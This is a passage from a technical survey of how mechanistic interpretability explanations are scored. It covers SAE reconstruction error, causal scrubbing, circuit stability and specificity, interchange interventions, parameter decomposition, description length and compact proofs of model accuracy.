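*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* records a disagreement about what it would mean for an explanation to miss half of a component's effect. One participant worried that the missing half could contain a different algorithm, but thought the ablation might have caused the gap. Any ablation gives the later layers unfamiliar inputs. It can change the scale of the residual stream, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other. Another participant saw no reason to attribute the gap to the ablation when the explanation could be wrong.

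One possible test is to let the rest of the model adapt to the explanation and see whether the loss recovers. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they corrected the layers after an SAE, and part of the damage disappeared. This does not prove that unfamiliar inputs caused that part of the damage, because the later layers may have learned to reconstruct the missing information from what was left.

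Gurnee's test is evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't explain all the damage SAE errors do. Random errors of the same size also produce activations that the model would never produce itself, but they did less damage.

The argument that the remainder is noise is that a trained model has many details nobody needs to understand. One participant expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and thought that explaining 99 per cent of one would be wildly difficult. Vaintrob similarly thinks that some of what lowers a model's loss is memorised trivia. Some changes in predictions may not matter either. If an SAE only reshuffles the probabilities of several wrong tokens, the KL divergence rises, but the model may have lost nothing of interest.

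A large remainder can also have little effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split the activations for a concept into a part built from directions that influence the model's choice of words, and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part from another concept put that second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. The test favours the first part, because the researchers chose its directions for their effect on the output, and the remainder might matter for something other than naming the concept.

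We have better evidence that SAE errors are structured overall than that they contain any particular missing feature. A linear map can predict much of the error, the same contexts remain hard to reconstruct at every dictionary size, and the errors lie along directions that later layers use. Pure noise would have none of these properties. But few researchers have identified what a specific part of the remainder does.

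John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the dialogue that precision is worth pursuing for its own sake. He wants researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the system. Finding such a set rules out influences from everything else, even before anyone understands the mechanism. He thought that Greenblatt's figure of 99 per cent was a reasonable everyday standard and that some cases might need much more. By this standard, a score of 77 per cent means that researchers are still missing a variable and should look for it in the remainder.

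If the remainder consists of rare features, larger dictionaries and more varied training text should capture them, though this will take increasing amounts of compute. A larger dictionary will still fail to capture the remainder if it is dense. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small additional channel that is always active, to capture subspaces that sparse latents do not learn. This would raise the score immediately, but researchers would still have to work out what information the channel carries.

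## High scores for wrong or ambiguous explanations

An explanation with a perfect reconstruction score can still be wrong, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on a given set of inputs, and most reconstruction scores compare only outputs or activations. The same is true of a circuit hypothesis, even one that describes in detail what each part does.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

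Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making every change to a model's activations that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. The main example in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A detects whether the first number is above 3, component B detects whether the second is, and component D combines their outputs to detect whether at least one is. The third number and another component, C, should be irrelevant. The test has five steps.

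1. The researchers draw the hypothesis as a diagram and match each node to a part of the network.
2. They pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the output. When the network needs the activation of a part in the diagram, they take it from a random input with the same value at that node. A's activation could come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both.
3. For parts outside the diagram, such as C, they use the activation from any random input.
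4. They continue backwards until they reach the network's inputs, so one run can combine activations from dozens of texts.
5. They average the loss over many runs and compare it with the original model's loss.

If a hypothesis is right, swapping activations that are equivalent under it should not change the loss. The trivial hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100 per cent. A score therefore means little unless the hypothesis rules something out.

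Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The team hypothesized that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks the nesting. The hypothesis scored 88 per cent when it described the first two heads in detail, 84 per cent when it described the third in detail, and 72 per cent when it did both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, and the final version combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

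These percentages use a scale where 0 is the loss with randomly shuffled labels and 100 is the model's normal loss of 0.0003 nats. A score of 72 per cent corresponds to a loss of 1.22 nats. Only 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, so predicting a 26 per cent chance of balance for every sequence would give a loss of 0.57 nats and a score of about 87 per cent. The scrubbed model therefore has a higher loss than a guess that ignores the input. It may still contain useful information, because resampling leaves it confident even when it is wrong.

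The second test examined induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple hypothesis, that the head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed it, recovered 35 per cent of the performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added other routes for information about the current token, and treated three earlier heads as a special case. These changes raised the score to 86 per cent. Here the score helped the researchers find what the simple hypothesis had left out.

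Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He couldn't tell whether a middling score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. The results contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability, and he now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that hypotheses about small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

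### Perfect scores for false hypotheses

Two programs are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, but they compare and move its items in different orders. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests whether causal scrubbing can tell such programs apart, using artificial computations whose steps are known in advance.

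One of these computations took two digits from 1 to 9 and gave a yes-or-no answer. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did a hypothesis that described a different calculation with the same answers on these digits. Random labels had a loss of 0.49, so both hypotheses recovered 100 per cent of the performance, although only one described the steps the program carried out.

Whether swaps can expose a wrong hypothesis depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. If one node in the diagram stands for "sorts the list", no swap can test what happens inside it. A diagram with a node for each step of quicksort would fail on a network that used mergesort. In another test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. Reversing the first two digits didn't change the loss, as expected, while more serious errors in the order gave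 higher losses.

Extensional equivalence also holds only for the tested inputs, so two mechanisms that agree on all of them may behave differently on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* therefore calls an interpretation "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that predicts the wrong outputs. In one example, the right answer is the sum of a list whose last entry is either 1 or −1, equally often. The program adds up the whole list correctly but then adds 2, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that entry with a random one:

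| Original last entry | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same | 50 per cent | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25 per cent | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25 per cent | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the performance, even though the swap changes the program's output in half of all cases. Such cancellation is more likely when a model makes many mistakes, because a swap can then improve some answers while making others worse.

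Comparing the outputs case by case would expose the error. One commenter on the post proposed using the KL divergence for this. Another objected that it would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference that has no effect on average performance. The first replied that a part with no net effect on one set of texts might matter a great deal on another. Average loss is enough to explain why a model does well on a particular test, but not to predict its behaviour on new text.

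Some errors don't show up in either comparison. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects, because inputs that match on one also match on the other. Shlegeris later suggested treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but the prediction can hold even if the hypothesis is false.

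### Circuits that change with the method

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that the faithfulness of published circuits depended on details of the ablation, such as whether researchers ablate components or the connections between them. If they ablate only the components outside a circuit, those inside it can still exchange information through connections that the circuit leaves out. Ablating those connections prevents this, so it is a stricter test of the circuit.

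The circuit a search finds also depends on the choice of examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures how much it varies. The paper studies GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: choosing the right name in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

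They found circuits with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that scores every connection at once. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

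The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them. Overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts. Part of the instability comes from the approximation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean, while the standard deviation of the approximate effect was often larger than the mean.

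Changing the search settings could produce almost entirely different circuits with the same score. The table shows six circuits for the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, and the last column is calculated from the reported sizes and overlaps.

| Connections in the circuit | Error | Connections shared with the 28-connection circuit |
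|---|---|---|
| 28 | 19 per cent | 28 |
| 23 | 20 per cent | 15 |
| 17 | 20 per cent | 4 |
| 16 | 20 per cent | 16 |
| 16 | 20 per cent | 13 |
| 10 | 20 per cent | 3 |

Some of these differences are harmless. One 16-connection circuit lies entirely within the largest circuit, so the two may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. The 10-connection circuit shares only three connections with the largest, and the error is no basis for choosing between them. On the name-choosing task, every circuit disagreed with this model on at least about 70 per cent of prompts, so the differences between the circuits may show only that the search had failed.

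Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one explanation. More data or better approximations might reduce instability, but they would not help if a model really contained several circuits that passed the same tests. Méloux and other researchers argued in 2025 that current criteria allow this. Méloux and colleagues now suggest reporting how much a circuit varies, and tentatively propose a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling it stable.

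### Circuits shared by unrelated tasks

A stable circuit may still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether the same circuit parts recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than others (specificity). The tests used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

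For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its examples. They ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They did this with two kinds of parts and two scoring methods, relevance patching (RelP) and a refined version of edge attribution patching (EAP-IG).

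| Measure | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| The same, RelP | 78.4 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

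Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Ablating an MLP used in every task will damage addition, but this doesn't show how the model adds. Ablating the parts unique to the addition circuit was more informative, since it removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

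Circuits built from smaller parts were not both specific and consistent, even when the parts were SAE latents. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani point out that circuits for different tasks might share parts because the model really does use the same general operation for many tasks. If so, it would be a mistake to call that operation the circuit for any one task.

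The choice of scoring method affected which heads and MLPs were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, compared with an average of 0.56 for circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Some hypotheses concern a quantity that no single component represents, such as the sum of two digits in the prompt. To test them, researchers need a mapping between the model's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. They often learn this mapping from data, but a flexible enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the model.

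Suppose a network gives every pair of digits its own activation vector but never adds the digits. A lookup table could assign the correct sum to each vector, which would make the sum appear to be a variable in the network. To test the effect of changing the sum from 6 to 9, researchers would use the table to convert 9 back into a vector. As long as some vector makes the later layers output 9, the table can map 9 to that vector, so the experiment would succeed every time even though all the addition took place in the table.

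In 2025, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that unrestricted mappings can match any neural network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs lead to different activations. They also trained mappings for language models with random weights. These models cannot choose the right name in a sentence, but the mappings still matched them perfectly to an algorithm for that task.

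The theorem does not apply to every mapping. Most researchers allow only linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't act as a lookup table. This restriction gives a high score some meaning, but only if models store the relevant variables linearly. A linear mapping would miss a variable stored in a more complicated way, and a mapping flexible enough to find it could also produce a high score when the model doesn't store the variable at all.

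### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Even with a linear decoder, an SAE can find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained transformers, on standard measures of quality and automatic tests of how interpretable the latents were. One likely reason is that text itself has structure, and random layers still give similar inputs similar activations. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a common word even if the model does nothing useful with that word.

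Other comparisons did find differences between trained and random networks. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights, most of its latents responded to single tokens, without the dependence on context they had seen in the trained model. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can check for the known board position. The SAEs recovered the position much better from trained models than from random ones. Tests for something a model had to learn therefore seem to separate trained from random networks better than general reconstruction or interpretability scores do.

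Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were partly fixed at random values. On real activations, these SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the directions the model uses.

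SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both runs. If each dictionary contains real features that the other lacks, neither is a complete list of the model's features.

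The latents could still be meaningful despite this disagreement. If the MLP had about 437,000 features that were equally easy to find, and each SAE found a random 131,072 of them, two SAEs would also share about 30 per cent. The same overlap could arise if the SAEs were dividing a continuous range of activations at arbitrary points. Neither the overlap nor the reconstruction score, which can be nearly identical for both SAEs, shows which explanation is correct.

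A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly using the wrong parts. For example, a network that draws any of 1,000 animals from its name might represent each animal as a combination of 50 attributes, such as size, colour and number of legs, and use each attribute separately in its later layers. An SAE with one latent per animal would reproduce every activation exactly with a single active latent. Explained variance and loss recovered would both be 100 per cent, but no latent would represent the number of legs.

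The animal latents are arguably not wrong, because the network does have a distinct activation for elephants. They are enough for a reader who only wants to know which animal the network is about to draw. But a reader would infer from the dictionary that the network has 1,000 separate drawing mechanisms. The dictionary would not show that changing one direction could put six legs on any animal, or that the network could draw an unfamiliar animal from a new combination of attributes.

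### Changing the model to suit the explanation

Researchers can also raise a score by training the model to work with its explanation. Chen, Engels and Tegmark did this by adding low-rank corrections to the model's weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix with 2,000 rows and columns has 4 million entries, but a rank-10 correction to it has only 40,000 adjustable numbers.

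The correction is small in that sense, but a score that depends on it measures the altered model, not the original. That is fine for anyone who plans to use the altered model, since the SAE is then part of the system. Researchers can go further and train a network to follow a chosen algorithm from the start. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes one such method, interchange intervention training. With a finished network, researchers have to guess which parts correspond to which variables, and they may miss a real structure if they guess wrong. Interchange intervention training avoids this problem.

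### Interchange interventions and internal checks

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent and checks that nothing changes, whereas an interchange intervention swaps activations that should differ and checks that the output changes exactly as predicted. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. The experimenter runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation that should represent $a+b$ with its value from a run on (4, 5, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

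If the network instead computes $b+c$ first, no part of it holds $a+b$, and the swap should usually give a different answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output, so it can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer on ordinary inputs. Geiger (2025) treats these swaps, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and SAEs as special cases of causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more complicated one.

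Interchange accuracy still looks only at outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, add a direct check of each internal step. Let $s_i(x)$ be the network's activations after step $i$ on input $x$, $\alpha_i$ a function that translates them into the concepts of the explanation, and $h_i$ the explanation of that step. They require

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(s_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

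for every step. In words, the explanation should predict what the network represents next from what it represents now, on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Three similar conditions compare the first several steps together and check that the network's answer survives when steps of the explanation replace its own.

Testing several steps together is necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 20 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues applied their conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that the model first reads the formula's clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false for the variables. The conditions depend on the translation functions, so a flexible enough $\alpha_i$ would bring back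 the lookup-table problem.

### Removing parts in any combination

Most tests of a circuit remove everything outside it at once, which can hide parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter, even though removing only one would change the output by 5.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this fact to set a stricter standard. The method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, divides a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another:

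$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

The last term, $\Delta$, is whatever the pieces do not cover. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's predictions should remain the same for every combination of $m_c$ values.

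There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones found by a search for the most damaging combinations. The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 on each token. The table shows the loss without $\Delta$ for different choices of $m_c$. The last column, a variant of the compute-equivalent score, gives the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss.

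| Pieces kept on each token | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100 per cent |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82 per cent |
| Random amounts between $g_c$ and 1 | 2.84 | 27 per cent |
| Each piece in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9 per cent |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 per cent |

One decomposition can score anywhere from 8 to 82 per cent, depending on the test. The 82 per cent score shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The lower scores come from testing whether a few pieces are enough on each token. The model did better with random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces than without them, so those pieces must contribute something.

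Deliberately searching for a harmful combination gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues do not consider complete robustness necessary, since a long search through thousands of unimportant pieces can add up many effects that would be negligible separately. But it is unclear how long a search an explanation should withstand, and the score depends heavily on that length.

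The same work shows that a simple circuit can be misleading. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found a circuit of 150 pieces responsible for this prediction. When they scaled each piece by its importance, the probability rose to 1.000. A harmful combination of pieces outside the circuit lowered it to 0.443, so those pieces still mattered.

When Braun and colleagues searched for circuits without testing harmful combinations, they found much smaller, tidier ones, which often reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, better than the model itself. A circuit can outperform its model if it leaves out parts that push the output away from the right answer, including those responsible for self-repair. They expect the same problem in much of the research on circuits, since most searches remove everything outside the circuit at once.

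### Confidence guarantees and their limits

Even a well-designed test uses a limited sample of inputs and swaps. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. The method first requires them to specify exactly which inputs and interventions the score averages over.

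If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard bound gives the number needed to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Getting a margin of error of one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence can take about 18,400 tests. Confidence intervals that adapt to the variation in the results need far fewer when the scores are nearly all alike. In Asiaee's experiments, they reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 30.

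The choice of interventions can affect a score more than the sample size does. Asiaee simplified a small network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping half of the 512 units in one layer. The best simplified version agreed with the original on 99 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but on only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are accurate estimates of agreement at their respective swap rates.

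Asiaee also tested circuits for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small. The experiment copied a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into an altered one and measured how much of the original preference returned. A 3-head circuit recovered 96.4 per cent and a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2 per cent. The method certified both as above 95 per cent, after 840 and 357 tests respectively.

The certificate does not show which circuit is the mechanism. The three heads act late in the process, so their activations on the normal prompt already contain the results of earlier heads. Copying those activations can restore the answer without revealing how the model worked it out. The score is also capped at 100 per cent, so a circuit that outperformed the model, like the one for "her", would count as a perfect match. Asiaee describes the method as a way to estimate a score, not to identify the right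 causal structure.

Another test is whether an explanation helps anyone predict something new. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools' descriptions may still have been true, since the transcript could have contained the same information. But a tool could score well on reconstruction without giving any advantage in this test.

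## Weighing a score against the length of the explanation

A complete copy of a network has a perfect reconstruction score but explains nothing, and the same is true of the trivial hypothesis in causal scrubbing that everything matters. Researchers therefore need to report an explanation's size along with its score.

A single part of an explanation can be as complicated as the network itself, so counting parts is not enough to measure the explanation's length. In episode 40 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, gives the example of a hypothesis with one node that runs the entire model. Very short explanations can mislead too. If a network always outputs the largest of several numbers, "it computes the maximum" predicts every output but doesn't explain how the network finds it.

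### The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

Researchers usually plot the score against a simple measure of size, such as the number of connections in a circuit or the number of active latents per token in an SAE. The best results form a curve called the Pareto frontier, on which a higher score always requires a larger explanation. If one method's curve lies above another's at every size, that method is better by these measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how large an explanation people can use.

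These curves usually flatten as the score rises. Suppose a behaviour depends on 1,000 components whose effects add up, and the second-largest effect is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on. The top 24 components account for half of the total effect, but reaching 90 per cent takes about 470 components and reaching 99 per cent takes about 930.

Real circuits that recover 99 per cent of the loss tend to include a large fraction of the model. Some researchers blame primitive methods, while others think that many small parts of a model contribute to each behaviour. A curve of score against explanation length cannot show which view is right, because it plots only the best explanations found so far.

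The number of active latents is also an incomplete measure of size. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in the data would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but it would only be a lookup table. And the curve does not show whether a score of 95 per cent with 100 latents is better than 90 per cent with 50, because that comparison requires a common scale for size and error.

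### Description length

The minimum description length principle favours whichever explanation lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs. Imagine sending $N$ activation vectors to a friend. You send the dictionary once, then the active latents for each vector, and finally a correction for whatever the SAE got wrong:

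$$L = L_{\text{dictionary}} + N\,L_0\,(B+\log_2 D) + L_{\text{error}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of latents, $L_0$ is the average number active on each vector, and $B$ is the number of bits for each latent's strength. Picking one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues replace the last term with a chosen error tolerance and compare only SAEs that meet it.

The paper's example is an SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on each token. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A lookup table with a latent for every possible 128-token passage has only one active latent, but it takes 1,999 bits to identify and 7 for its strength, or 2,006 in total. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies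 two terms that its formula adds.) The lookup table's dictionary would also be astronomically large. The SAE's dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or 1.5 bits per vector over 100 million vectors.

The comparison favours the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance and the alternatives are exact. By a standard result in information theory, sending 768 numbers with an error of 7 per cent of their variance requires at most about $384\log_2(1/0.07)$, or 1,470 bits, on average. The SAE therefore barely beats a code that assumes no structure, although a more efficient code for its latents would widen the gap. Reducing the error from 7 per cent to 1 could take up to 1,080 more bits, about three-quarters of what the SAE used for the first 93 per cent.

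The sparsest dictionary can also differ from the one that gives the shortest description. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present half the time. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an average of 1 active latent and needs 2 bits per input. An SAE with separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" has an average of 0.75 active latents but needs 2.43 bits, so it is sparser but gives a longer description. If A and B occurred together 45 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent each, the second SAE would need only 1.57 bits and would be better on both measures.

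Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea by comparing SAEs that reconstructed handwritten digits with the same error. Narrow dictionaries learned tiny fragments, and very wide ones learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Other researchers apply the principle to a model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides the weights into components with a training loss derived from description length. One setting controls how finely the weights are divided, and at zero all the components merge into the original network, which is again the trivial explanation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead trains for as few important pieces as possible on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* combines five losses for accuracy and simplicity. The researchers choose how much each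 loss counts, and therefore how much error to accept for a smaller explanation, so the total is not a length in bits.

A short code for the activations may still leave thousands of latents for people to interpret. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore adds two lengths, one for the decomposed model and one for the interpretation of its parts. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, it sets a tolerance for error.

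### Compact proofs

A proof about a model's accuracy provides another measure of size. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program $C$ that reads a model's weights and returns a number. They prove once that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy:

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy} \quad \text{for every possible set of weights}$$

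Running the program on a particular model gives a guaranteed lower bound. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A better explanation should give a higher bound with the same number of operations, or the same bound with fewer.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires no understanding of how the model works, because a program can run it on every input and count the right answers. Checking half the inputs takes half the work and guarantees an accuracy of about 50 per cent, and checking none guarantees 0 per cent.

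Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next one down, so it attends mostly to the largest and copies it to the output.

The "cubic" proof in the table checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of all 16.8 million inputs. If the model is right on all such sequences relevant to a given input, it must also be right on that input. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The last column estimates how many free numbers each proof's assumptions leave unexplained.

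| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9 per cent | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3 per cent | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2 per cent | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6 per cent | 4,000 |

The cubic proof's bound is less than five percentage points lower, and the proof takes about one four-millionth of the work. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Even among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, the closeness of the match explained 41 per cent of the variance in the bound.

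*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method assesses accuracy and simplicity together. But the method does not combine them into one number, so someone still has to decide whether the 95 per cent proof is better than the shorter 70 per cent one.

### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. An earlier explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For many of the networks where their explanation failed, they found specific ways the network departed from it.

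Standard interventions had not exposed the problem with the earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a useless bound as only weak evidence against it, because even a good explanation can yield a useless bound if it is translated clumsily into a proof.

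In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. The true error of this approximation was 3 to 5 per cent. Without running every input, they could guarantee only an upper bound of 48 to 70 per cent, because they could not show with little computation that overestimates in some places cancel underestimates in others.

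In the same model, fit to the outputs was a misleading guide to which algorithm the MLP mainly uses. The formula for the MLP's main algorithm had an $R^2$ of 0.86 with the model's outputs, while the formula for a rival algorithm had 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker signals, carried by the same neurons, that compensate where the main algorithm does badly. When they isolated the main algorithm's contribution, the first formula's $R^2$ rose to 0.99 and the rival's fell to 0.85.

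More recent work extends guarantees to other kinds of explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. It also guarantees that the circuits are minimal in various senses.

Gross told Filan about a project on crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of several layers at once. The idea is to check every pair of latents for interactions instead of every input. Gross expected the resulting bounds to be worthless as guarantees but hoped that the largest error terms would show which latents interact. He was not sure the method would take less work than brute force.

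### The problem of unstructured noise

Small errors without an apparent pattern are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. In the models that find the largest number, one direction in the attention matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next, and the rest looks almost random. Removing the part of the attention that depends on position changed the average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so by the usual standards of ablation such leftovers have no effect.

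A proof has to show that the parts an explanation leaves out do nothing, which is hard because small errors can add up. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model is almost always correct, but a proof that assumes the worst case cannot guarantee it. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the attention matrices separately, the worst-case error in the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless.

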